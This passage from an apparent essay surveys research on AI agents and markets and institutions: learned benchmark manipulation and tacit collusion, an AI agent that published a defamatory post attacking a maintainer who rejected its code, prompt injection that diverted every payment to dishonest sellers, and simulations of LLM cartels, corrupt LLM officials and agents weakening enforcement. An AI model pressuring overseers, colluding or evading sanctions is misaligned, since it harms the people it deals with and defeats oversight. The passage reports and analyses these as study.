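Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, tested whether software could learn this by trial and error. Their experiment, carried out with the computer scientist Michael Wellman, works as follows:

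1. Many background traders buy and sell in a simulated market. They follow simple fixed rules and have no stake in the benchmark.
2. One additional trader holds contracts outside the market whose value depends on the benchmark.
3. The simulation calculates the benchmark from the trades in the market, including that trader's own.
4. In some versions, the trader follows a simple manipulative rule. In others, it uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned more.

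The manipulating trader earned less from its trades than it would have without manipulation, but its gains on outside contracts more than made up the difference. A reward that included those contracts was enough for the learning program to learn manipulation without having it explained.

Manipulation reduced the gains from trading itself. The combined gains of everyone trading in the market still rose, because that total includes the manipulator's profit on its contracts but leaves out the equal losses of the people on the other side of those contracts. With those losses counted, manipulation left everyone together worse off.

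The background traders never learn, which makes manipulation easier than it might be in practice. A real trader who noticed someone regularly overpaying before the benchmark was set would sell to them, making it more expensive to move the price. Two manipulators with opposite contracts might also cancel out each other's effect on the price.

Benchmark design can also deter manipulation. Duffie and Dworczak show that if the administrator can't tell when someone splits a large trade into small ones, the best simple averaging method weights trades by volume. If every trade had equal weight, a manipulator could gain influence by splitting one trade into a hundred. Measuring over a longer period also helps because it includes more trades by others. In the example, if others had traded 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the contract would not have covered enough units to make overpaying profitable.

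### AI traders that hold back

Traders can also make a price less informative by trading too little. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, simulates a few traders who have private information about what an asset is worth. If they all trade heavily on it, the price soon reflects what they know and little profit is left, so each earns more when they all hold back. When Q-learning programs acted as the traders, they ended up holding back without communicating.

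In some conditions the cause was punishment, as in Calvano's experiment. When the price moved too much, a program responded as if someone had traded aggressively, and traded aggressively itself for a while. In other conditions the cause was a flaw in how the programs learned, which Hadfield and Koh call a learning trap.

Suppose heavy trading earns $10 on average, with large random swings, and light trading earns a steady $4. If a program loses $30 the first few times it trades heavily, it gives that strategy a low score and stops using it, so the score is never corrected. If it wins $50 the first few times, it keeps trading heavily, and the score falls to the right level. Bad luck therefore has a lasting effect that good luck doesn't. When several programs share this flaw, they all trade too lightly and profit from each other's mistake.

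With either cause, a company's share price is a weaker warning of an expected fine, so the cause matters little to institutions that rely on market prices. It matters more to someone trying to fix the problem, because better learning methods would remove the flaw but leave the punishment in place. These results come from a small group of similar programs, and a single well-funded trader using a different method might trade heavily and correct the price.

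### What the law looks for

American antitrust law bans agreements to fix prices. High prices alone do not break the law, even if each firm keeps them high because it expects the others to do the same. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, explained in 1988 that such pricing is difficult to ban partly because a court could hardly order a firm to set its prices without considering how its competitors would respond.

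If real companies had sent the emails in Andon Labs' simulation, proving an agreement would have been easy. The agents proposed and accepted prices in writing, and Fable 5 recorded that the plan was collusion. A company might argue that it never authorised the emails, but courts have long held companies responsible for agreements their employees make at work. An agreement would be harder to prove in the GPT-4 experiment, because the agents kept prices high without communicating.

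Most real cases fall between these two, because the competitors buy the same software. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords based partly on confidential data they had supplied. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents and could be trained only on data at least a year old. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, holding that buying the same product was not in itself a restraint of trade.

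California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because people suing under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million.

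The two laws affect the deterrence condition by raising both the chance and the size of a penalty. They do little about the kind of pricing seen in the GPT-4 experiment. Two companies that use the same language model and feed it each other's public prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm, but without an agreement or coercion, neither would be breaking AB 325. Opus 5's threats to its rivals look more like coercion, though a prosecutor would still have to show that the prices it demanded came from a common algorithm.

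The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should forbid certain kinds of pricing algorithm, even if companies had made no agreement. Investigators can test a pricing agent in ways they can't test a human manager. They can put it in a simulated market, force its rival to cut prices and see whether it retaliates. This approach would partly answer the difficulty Breyer raised, since a court could forbid a program to retaliate. With language models, the test would also have to cover the prompt, and a company could pass with one prompt and then use another. The law would also need to protect ordinary price matching, because a shop that matches a competitor's lower price is often just competing.

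Enforcers have begun to ask companies what their software does. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior criminal enforcement official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He said a company can't claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

Manipulation law has a different gap, because American regulators generally have to show that a person accused of manipulating a commodity price meant to create an artificial one. In 2018, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission failed to show this in its case against the trading firm DRW. DRW held contracts whose daily value depended on bids placed during a 15-minute window, and it placed many bids in that window. The judge accepted that the firm believed the contracts were underpriced and was willing to trade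 at the prices it bid.

That defence depends on what people believed, and a reinforcement-learning program may have no belief about what a contract is worth. Its operator could truthfully say that nobody intended to move the price. A separate rule covers reckless deception as well as deliberate fraud, so it might apply to an operator who ignored obvious warnings. In the simulation, one such warning was that the manipulator's trading became less profitable while its outside contracts gained. An operator could monitor its agents for that pattern. It could also leave the firm's outside contracts out of a trading agent's reward, so that the agent would gain nothing by moving the benchmark.

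## An AI agent's attack on a software maintainer's reputation

People use both reputations and prices to decide whom to deal with, and a false reputation misleads them much as a false price does. In February 2026, an AI agent tried to damage the reputation of a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code. The maintainer knew of no earlier case of this kind outside laboratory tests.

### From rejection to apology

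Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Like many free software projects, it had been receiving a lot of poor code written with AI, so the maintainers began requiring that a human who understands the code be involved in every new contribution (Shambaugh, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

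An account called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the library faster. The account's website identified it as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its user's computer and across the internet with little supervision. On 10 February, Shambaugh rejected the change because the task was for human contributors. The task was also meant for beginners, and he had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it, so that they would have something to learn on.

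The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post called Shambaugh insecure and prejudiced and claimed that he feared AI would make him worthless. It mixed real details of his work with invented ones and used personal information from elsewhere on the web. According to Mossdorf, in *WTF*, it tried to make him look like a hypocrite by complaining that he had rejected a 36% speed improvement after contributing a 25% improvement himself. The agent wrote "Judge the code, not the coder" under the closed request and linked to the post.

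Other maintainers objected, and Shambaugh wrote a patient reply about how the project expects contributors to behave. The next day, the agent published an apology in which it admitted it had "crossed a line", but it kept submitting code to other projects. The matplotlib maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having, regardless of who wrote it.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, but did not explain why it kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the agent's account became inactive.

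### How far the agent acted alone

In an account that Shambaugh published, the operator said the agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. The operator sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and said their only response to the complaints that followed was to tell the agent to act more professionally.

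The agent's personality came from a text file named SOUL.md. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech, not "stand down" when it was right, and not be an asshole. It contained no mention of attacking people and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared, so either the operator or the agent may have written them.

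Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. His main evidence is the account's activity on GitHub, the website that hosts matplotlib's code. He found that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. The long posts also appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand, and their style was quite unlike the operator's.

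This is good evidence that an AI system wrote the attack, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it. An operator can type "write a post about how unfair he is" in a few seconds, and the activity on GitHub would look the same. In an interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh acknowledged that someone could have steered the agent part of the time.

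The operator's messages to the agent would probably settle the question, but only the agent's GitHub activity is public. The operator is anonymous and has a reason to play down any involvement. One sentence of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the context suggests a missing "not". The operator also switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which model produced the attack. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the person who deployed the agent as unknown.

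Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to everyone else, because personal attacks now take little effort to produce either way. That is true for the victims, but the degree of autonomy matters for prevention. A penalty for ordering an attack would not apply to an operator who never reads what the agent publishes, whereas a penalty for careless supervision would. Even on the most innocent version of events, this operator had repeatedly told the agent not to ask before replying to people.

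### Why a maintainer is easy to pressure

A maintainer acts like a regulator on a small scale. He applies a rule to strangers who don't want it applied, and he can refuse them. But he isn't paid for this work, has no legal department, and often has no institution to answer critics for him.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's subversion model, an enforcer gives in when the pressure on him, A, is at least as large as his benefit from applying the rule, B. Shambaugh told Weiss that he volunteers as a maintainer because he likes working with people and wants to give something back to science. Rejecting one piece of code does little to serve either purpose, so B is probably small for a single decision.

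The attack on Shambaugh's character was an attempt to impose A, and it cost the operator almost nothing. Suppose a maintainer would give up $50 worth of his time to uphold the rule in one case. If answering a personal attack takes him a day that he values at $300, he would do better to accept the code whenever he expects that refusing it would bring an attack. An agent that can write the attack for $1 could therefore get him to accept the code.

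The attack on Shambaugh did not get the request reopened. He was unusually well prepared. He knew that the author was probably an AI agent, so he did not fear an angry stranger coming to his house. He had already had his personal information removed from data brokers, and he could spend hours that day drafting a public reply. Other maintainers took his side. He told Weiss that the attack hadn't bothered him personally and that he was more excited about volunteering than before.

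The timing of the attack also made it less effective. In the model, an enforcer gives way to avoid pressure. But the agent had already published its post and did not offer to remove it if the maintainer reopened the request, so he had little to gain from reopening it. A threat made before his decision would have fitted the model better.

A published attack can still affect later decisions, because another maintainer who has read about it may accept an agent's code to avoid trouble, and nobody would know why. Such attacks were probably rare at the time. Daniel Stenberg leads the software project curl and had dealt with poor AI-written bug reports for two years. In The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), he said that people often argue when he dismisses a report, but that he couldn't recall a personal attack. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute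 reported that an agent under test had used false identities to pressure a real maintainer.

The agent had more success with the public. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with it, generally where someone had linked to the agent's post rather than his account. He wasn't conducting a survey, so the true share could be quite different. A reader who had seen only the agent's version might understandably believe it, since checking the claims meant reading a technical discussion and most people had no reason to bother.

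The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the case with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh regards this as reputation working properly, because readers knew whom to blame and the site risked losing their trust.

Nobody knew whom to blame for MJ Rathbun. GitHub allows automated accounts if the holder accepts responsibility for them, but The Register found that GitHub doesn't specify whether the holder must provide a working public email address or answer complaints. Shambaugh would have needed a subpoena to GitHub, and probably another to an email company, to identify the operator. Even then, he might have had no case. He told Weiss that he did not think the post was libellous.

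### How a record restrains strangers

Two petrol stations on the same road can punish each other's price cuts because they compete every day. But if a seller sends a broken camera to a one-time buyer, the buyer can't retaliate by refusing to deal with him again, because they were never going to.

A public record solves this problem by letting other people do the punishing. They see what the seller did and refuse to buy from him, or offer him less. Michihiro Kandori worked out the theory in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), where strangers can sustain cooperation if each carries a label that reflects past conduct. If g is what a seller gains by cheating one customer, and L is the future profit lost through a bad record, honesty pays when

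g < L

There is good evidence that buyers value a seller's record. In an experiment published by Paul Resnick and colleagues in 2006, an established eBay dealer sold matched lots of old postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more for the lots sold under his usual name.

The condition assumes that a seller can't escape a bad record. If a seller can start again under a new identity at cost k, they will do so when k is less than L, so cheating is profitable when g is larger than the smaller of L and k.

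Suppose a selling agent can gain $150 by shipping a counterfeit, but the resulting bad rating would cost it $2,000 in future profit. If its identity is permanent, it earns more by shipping the real product. But if its operator can open a new account for $50 and lose nothing else, cheating yields a $100 profit, and the operator can repeat it indefinitely. Making the bad rating ten times as damaging wouldn't deter the cheating, just as raising a fine doesn't deter a firm that can defeat the enforcer for less than the fine.

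Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers. If they pay a new seller $5 less on each of the first 30 sales, starting again costs $200, and the counterfeit is no longer worth shipping. But honest newcomers also lose $150. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) that, in a model where people can change names freely and sometimes make mistakes, no arrangement produces much more cooperation than making newcomers accept worse terms until they have built a reputation.

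An entry fee would also raise k, but it would shut out honest people who can't afford it. A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested charging AI agents $100 in bitcoin for each submission. Another reader wondered whether some agents would extort the money from strangers. A deposit that the project refunded for acceptable code would be easier on good contributors, but someone would still have to judge the code, and maintainers are trying to reduce that work.

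### When someone can alter the record

People who cheat don't need a new identity to escape a bad rating if they can delete it. The economist Harry Pei analyses this in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024), which Hadfield and Koh discuss in connection with AI agents. In his model, strangers meet at random and see each other's records, but each person can erase entries from their own. In any single meeting, cheating is more profitable whatever the other person does.

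Pei finds that people who stay in the market long enough will almost always cheat. This reverses the usual result, in which a longer future makes cooperation easier because people have more to lose. It happens partly because someone with an excellent record can cheat, erase the evidence and keep that record. Only people still building a record have a reason to be honest. When people stay for an intermediate length of time, some honesty can survive if they gain more from cheating an honest partner than from cheating another cheat.

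An AI agent doesn't retire, and a company can keep one in the market for years, so the pessimistic case may apply. But that case depends on people being able to erase entries from the records, and a platform can prevent this by keeping the records itself.

Keeping out false entries is harder for a platform. If a restaurant has 20 reviews that average 4.5 stars, eight false one-star reviews bring the average down to 3.5, and the restaurant then needs 56 honest five-star reviews to get back to 4.5. A platform could accept reviews only from people who had paid for a meal, so an attacker would have to buy a meal for each false review. This wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, whose reputation depends on whatever a search engine finds. He worries that an AI tool screening a future job application might find the attack and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite.

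### Agents as gullible customers

Reputation restrains a seller only if buyers can tell a real reputation from a fake one. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft tested how well AI agents do this in a simulated market. Agents acting for customers searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, compared offers and paid. The experiments used entirely synthetic data, with 100 customers and 300 businesses that were either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors.

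Some businesses tried to attract customers dishonestly by claiming false credentials, inventing crowds of satisfied customers, or making alarming claims about their competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message so that the customer's agent would follow them as if they came from its user.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these tactics, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted nearly all of them. But prompt injection diverted every payment to the dishonest business when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also paid more to businesses that had merely invented credentials or popularity.

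Even without any dishonesty by businesses, the agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. This made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better product. A good record does little for a seller in such a market, because customers who take the first offer don't compare sellers.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and two of the most easily misled were small, so current agents may well do better. The simulated market also did not change over time, so a restaurant that invented awards faced no consequences from disappointed customers. The experiment therefore measures how easily agents accept false claims, not whether bad ratings would eventually hurt the businesses that make them.

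In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had shopping agents choose products in a mock online store and randomly varied each product's price, rating, number of reviews and position on the page. Agents were more likely to choose a product if it had a better rating, more reviews or a label saying that the store recommended it. Position also had a large effect, but different models preferred different positions. Because the features were varied randomly, we can say that they caused the choices. A seller who bought fake reviews would therefore sell more to these agents.

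A seller could also adapt its listing to the agents. Allouah and colleagues found that small changes to a product's description sometimes greatly increased its share of sales. If millions of customers use the same shopping agent, a seller can test hundreds of descriptions on its own copy of the agent and publish the one that works best. Human shoppers are harder to exploit because they react differently to the same phrase.

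Companies have tried something similar outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons containing hidden instructions for the visitor's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. They found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. The count doesn't measure how often the assistants followed the instructions or whether anyone bought something as a result.

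### The price of a lasting identity

Shambaugh wants rules that would require AI agents to be identifiable and traceable to their operators, and would make platforms enforce both requirements. Such rules would raise k, the cost of starting again in the example above. The size of the increase depends on what the identity belongs to.

An agent's record would have to belong to its operator, and every agent that the operator ran would share it. An account name is easy to replace, and thousands of unrelated agents may run on the same model. The agent itself is also hard to identify over time. Shambaugh told Weiss that changing an agent's core personality makes it a different entity, and an operator can do that by editing a text file. The certificates that Arbel and colleagues propose for AI-run companies do something similar to an operator-level record, but k is about $300 for an operator who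 can register another company for that amount.

The obvious drawback of identifying the people who operate AI agents is the loss of privacy. People sometimes need to publish anonymously, for example to expose an employer's wrongdoing, and some of them will want an AI agent's help. Public anger can also be out of proportion to the offence. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt.

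As a compromise, a platform could hold the operator's name and disclose it only under a court order. Shambaugh could then have identified the operator with one subpoena, while angry strangers could not. But hackers can steal a list of names, and a government that dislikes its critics can demand it.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to stop people from escaping a bad record while keeping their identities private. A registrar checks a person's identity and allows that person one pseudonym for each website. The person sends the chosen pseudonym in encrypted form, and the registrar signs it without being able to read it. The website accepts only signed pseudonyms. The registrar can tell who has already used their allowance for a site, but neither the registrar nor the site can link a pseudonym to a person. An operator whose agent cheated customers on that site could not escape the bad rating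 by registering there under a new pseudonym.

This works well against a seller of counterfeits but less well against an attack like the one on Shambaugh, because a victim who wants damages would have nobody to sue. It also makes honest mistakes harder to leave behind. A site could reduce this problem by letting old entries expire, but that would also shorten the punishment for cheats.

None of these schemes can force an identity on software that people run on their own computers. A platform can refuse to carry posts from unregistered agents, but it has to recognise them first. Shambaugh told Weiss that he had been lucky, because MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent. He closed its request because of that disclosure, which gives the next operator a reason to omit it. People also pose as agents. Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that they produced 54% of the activity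 on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. If only agents have to register, an agent can avoid the rule by posing as a person. Preventing this would mean checking everyone, including people who have never used an AI agent.

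## Language-model agents under fixed rules and in public office

The attack on Shambaugh happened once, and the messages that would explain it are private. In a simulation, researchers can repeat the same situation many times and control whether the agents can influence the institution that restrains them.

### A market whose rules the agents cannot change

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether sanctions stop language models from dividing a market between them. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell products A and B. One firm makes A for $40 and B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. Each round, the firms choose how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. They see past prices and profits and keep notes, but they can't write to each other. Their instructions are to maximise long-run profit.

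The firms can avoid competing by dividing the market, with each making only its cheaper product. The market is copied from an earlier study, in which a product's price was $100 minus $0.50 for every unit of it the firms made. With that demand, competing firms would each make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earn about $1,444 a round. If each made 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, it would earn $1,800 a round, about $356 more.

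The researchers compared three conditions:

- No governance: the firms simply pursue profit.
- Written instructions: the prompt forbids collusion, market division and restricting output, and says that someone may be monitoring. Nothing happens to a firm that disobeys.
- Enforced sanctions: a program looks for signs of collusion in the firms' output. It issues warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and can finally suspend a firm from the market. Firms that stop dividing the market can regain good standing.

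The agents have no way to change the sanctions. The program publishes its rules before the first round and applies fixed numerical thresholds, so there is no official to persuade or bribe. (A firm could still learn to stay just below a threshold, which the researchers list as a limitation.)

They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialises in one product and how far one firm dominates each product, both compared with normal competition. For example, a run counts as severe if a firm's specialisation is more than two and a half times the competitive level.

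| Condition (90 runs each) | Mean score | Strong or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 3.10 | 71% | 50% |
| Written instructions | 3.02 | 69% | 44% |
| Enforced sanctions | 1.82 | 24% | 6% |

The runs covered six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sanctions lowered the mean score in all six. Written instructions made little difference overall, though GPT-5 Mini paired with itself scored worse with them than without them.

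This is good evidence that enforcement changed what the agents did, but it's less clear that the fines were responsible. In the sanctions condition, every firm also received a notice each round with its current status and advice to diversify across products. The written instructions also condemned specialising, but they didn't show whether a firm was currently specialising. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would separate the two effects. The researchers had also tuned the sanctions in pilot runs.

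The fines were large enough to matter. At the lowest rate, a firm earning $1,800 would pay $630, so dividing the market stops being worthwhile if a firm expects that fine in more than about 57% of rounds. But the agents often changed their behavior only after they were punished. The program imposed 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or sanction.

The score also measures market division, which may not harm buyers. In the earlier study, firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which the scale would rate as severe. But 85 units of each product would reach the market and sell for $57.50, less than the competitive price of about $63. In the new experiment, total profits fell by 16% under sanctions, but that figure is after fines, so it doesn't show whether buyers paid less. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) adds that a score based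 on outcomes can't distinguish a cartel that firms enforce from an accidental pattern that looks like one.

Another experiment found that fines had almost no effect on prices. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) used a small DeepSeek model in the two-firm pricing game described earlier, where the competitive price is $1.47. Without fines, the average price was $1.67. When another language model acted as a "Warden" and imposed fines, the average was $1.64, a difference well within the margin of error.

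The size of the fines probably explains much of the disagreement. The Warden's fines were generally a few percent of profits, while the extra profit from high prices was about 18% of the total. Fines that small wouldn't deter a profit-maximising firm even if it were certain to pay them. In the same paper, telling the small model to avoid collusion made it set prices erratically, but similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, which is a reason not to dismiss written instructions altogether.

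### Agents as government bodies

Governments have begun giving AI systems narrow administrative jobs, and in 2025 Albania appointed one as a minister to tackle corruption. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested how language models behave when they hold public authority.

The simulation used Concordia, software that runs language-model agents in a shared story. Each agent plays an institution such as a treasury, central bank or parliament, with its own goals and powers, and describes its actions in words. Another language model, the game master, decides what happens next. Its instructions don't call for corruption, and it prevents one agent from dictating what another does.

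The researchers wrote three templates for the government, which they say do not represent real countries:

- "Federal" has 28 agents in separate branches, including courts and an audit office.
- "Communist" has 21 agents, with power concentrated in a general secretary and a politburo, and a central plan for the economy.
- "Socialist" has 23 agents, with an elected parliament, a constitutional court, and a formal role for labour organisations.

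Gemini 3 Flash, which played no part in the simulation, then judged the transcripts in short segments, checking for 14 kinds of misconduct. Eight of them, including bribery, theft, fraud and favouritism, counted as "core corruption". A run counted as corrupt if at least one segment contained a case that the judge rated as serious enough and was confident about. The table gives the share of runs with core corruption.

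| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government mattered more than the model, except where a model misbehaved nearly everywhere. The full table suggests the opposite. The averages for the templates across all six models range only from 57% to 74%, while the averages for the models across all templates range from 23% to 100%. The conclusion does hold if only GPT-5 mini and Claude are included. But leaving out models because they behave badly under every template is bound to make the templates look more important.

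The worst template also differs between GPT-5 mini and Claude. Each figure comes from only 8 to 12 runs, so Claude's 60% under the federal template is compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%.

The paper suggests that sufficiently capable models overwhelm the effect of institutions. This is hard to accept because the model with a 100% corruption rate is small, while Claude, which is far more capable, had the lowest rate.

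The results also don't show that oversight prevents corruption, because the templates differ in their economies, ministries and number of agents as well as in who checks whom. The federal template had courts and auditors but did about as badly as the communist one. The paper says light safeguards helped in some settings, but it marks its planned comparison of safeguards as not run.

The judge's possible errors add further uncertainty. The study has 28,112 segments, or about 156 for each of the table's 180 runs if spread evenly. At that length, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of clean segments would wrongly flag 79% of clean runs. The real error rate must be below 1% in at least some settings, because Claude had ten runs without core corruption under the socialist template. When human annotators checked 200 segments, they agreed with 82% of the judge's flags.

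But the annotators had to decide whether a segment contained corruption, not whether an agent committed it. One of the judge's model examples of bribery is a report that fuel smugglers had paid off transport officers, which an agent playing an honest transport ministry might write after uncovering the scheme.

These agents ran the courts and the regulators, so they could in principle do what the factory's agent would need to do to escape a fine. The six kinds of misconduct that the judge classed outside core corruption include regulatory capture, sabotaging accountability and selective enforcement. The published figures combine these six with core corruption, but subtracting the core corruption total from the combined total shows that at least 26 of the 180 runs contained at least one of the six. The figures don't show how often an agent weakened an enforcer to avoid a penalty.

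### A court that reverses its rulings

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, simulated a company and three workers in an isolated town over four months. The company's agent tried to maximise profit, while the workers' agents tried to maximise their welfare, an index of wages, hours, savings and the company's spending on safety. The workers could negotiate, strike or sue. Language models also acted as judge and legislator. The legislator periodically reviewed the lawsuits and could change the law, so the agents could influence the law by suing.

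When the legislature closed one loophole, the company looked for another. In one case, it paid $29.50 an hour when the legal minimum was $30, and went back to $30 after the workers sued. The workers' average welfare was 67.5 when laws could develop and 58.8 when there was no law. The company's search for loopholes is a finding about the agent's behaviour, though an unsurprising one given its instructions to maximise profit.

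To simulate corruption, the researchers then gave every ruling or change in the law that favoured the workers a 70% chance of being reversed. The paper describes the company as influencing judges and legislators, but the company neither caused these reversals nor paid for them. The workers did worse, which follows almost directly from randomly reversing most of the decisions in their favour.

The bias was fixed, but the agents could choose how to respond to it. The company filed an average of 4.3 lawsuits per run with corruption and 0.8 without it, while the workers filed 3.7 with corruption and 7.0 without it. With only six runs in each setting, the fall in the workers' lawsuits could be due to chance, but the increase in the company's is much clearer. That increase suggests that an agent will make more use of a court that favours it, so a biased institution could give its beneficiaries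 a further advantage. The average number of acts of protest and sabotage by workers was 5.7 in both settings, although the paper says that corruption drove workers to such acts.

In another comparison, workers had to pay $200 to sue, and the time counted as absence from work. Their average welfare was 69.6 with these costs and 74.7 without them. The researchers think the costs deterred workers from suing, but workers who faced them filed slightly more lawsuits (5.8 per run, compared with 5.5). The prompts explain some of the other results. For example, workers never sued when the researchers prompted them to believe that companies always win in court.

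### How far role-play can be trusted

A language model playing a politburo may write about corruption because stories about politburos often contain it. Vedanta and Kumaraguru partly checked for this by removing the labels "communist", "socialist" and "federal" from GPT-5 mini's prompts, and found a broadly similar pattern. But the name "Politburo" would still reveal the setting.

Evidence about deterrence has the same problem. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues asked models to predict what people of various ages, incomes and backgrounds would do when tempted to commit one of three crimes, such as stealing a luxury handbag. In the results for one country, no simulated person committed any of the crimes when the prompt described serious consequences, which for theft meant one to two years in prison. These results are predictions about how people respond to punishment, so they don't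 show that punishment would deter the model making them.

The prompts can also encourage misconduct. The workers' prompt allowed illegal actions, including sabotage, if the reward seemed worth the risk, so their sabotage is weak evidence that agents would break the law without permission.

None of the simulated penalties cost anyone real money. This is a bigger problem for the simulated officials than for the agents, since a real company's purchasing agent would also receive a fine as a number in a message. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a judge gives in because a company can damage his career or exhaust his patience, and a language model playing a judge has neither. These experiments don't show whether such a model would be harder to intimidate than a human judge or easier to fool with a clever argument.

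### The missing experiment

*Institutional AI* supports the claim that sanctions can restrain AI agents while enforcement is intact. It provides little evidence of what the same agents would do if they could influence enforcement. The agents playing government bodies had that influence, but the study did not test what they would do to escape a penalty. *Law in Silico* had penalties and a biased court, but the bias arose by chance, without the agents doing anything to obtain it.

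A better test would let agents choose between paying a penalty and spending money to weaken it. The market in *Institutional AI* could be adapted for this. Suppose firms that divide the market have an 80% chance of a $630 fine each round. The expected fine is $504, which is more than the $356 they gain, so they should compete. Now let a firm pay to halve its chance of a fine for the next ten rounds. The expected fine falls to $252, and dividing the market becomes worth $104 a round, or $1,040 over ten rounds. A firm that cares only about profit should be willing to pay $500 for this but not $1,500. If agents followed that pattern, they would be treating enforcement as a cost to reduce.

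Agents might refuse to pay a "bribe" but readily pay for "regulatory affairs", so the researchers should describe the same payment in several ways. They should also offer other things to buy, such as market research, because offering only one extra item is close to recommending it. In a harder version, the agents would have no menu of options and could write freely to a language model acting as the regulator. This would show whether they thought of influencing it by themselves, although such a regulator might be unrealistically easy to persuade.

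The experiment could also test whether agents would pay to weaken enforcement for everyone. If one firm's payment halved the chance of a fine for both, each might wait for the other to pay. Agents that can divide a market without communicating might still share the cost, as the railroads did.

No experiment of this kind seems to have been published, though one could easily be missed among the many new papers on AI agents. Some studies barely simulate the regulator. One treatment in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), for example, consists of a prompt telling the agents that an antitrust regulator is watching and may impose penalties.

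The closest work may be *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026), which uses data from about 80,000 simulated games. In the study, a regulator calculates how two parties would fare under different market rules, given the AI models available to act for them, and picks the fairest rules. When a new model comes out, the regulator repeats the calculation and may choose different rules, so a company could change a market's rules by releasing a model, without lobbying. However, the regulator in this study always tries to be fair, and the parties can't bribe it.

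## How an impact measure would score a lobbying decision

An impact measure could lead an agent not to lobby even when lobbying costs less than the fines it would avoid. Researchers designed the two best-known measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, to stop robots from breaking vases or bumping into people. But their formulas aren't limited to physical objects, so in principle they can also score a change to a regulator.

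### Relative reachability

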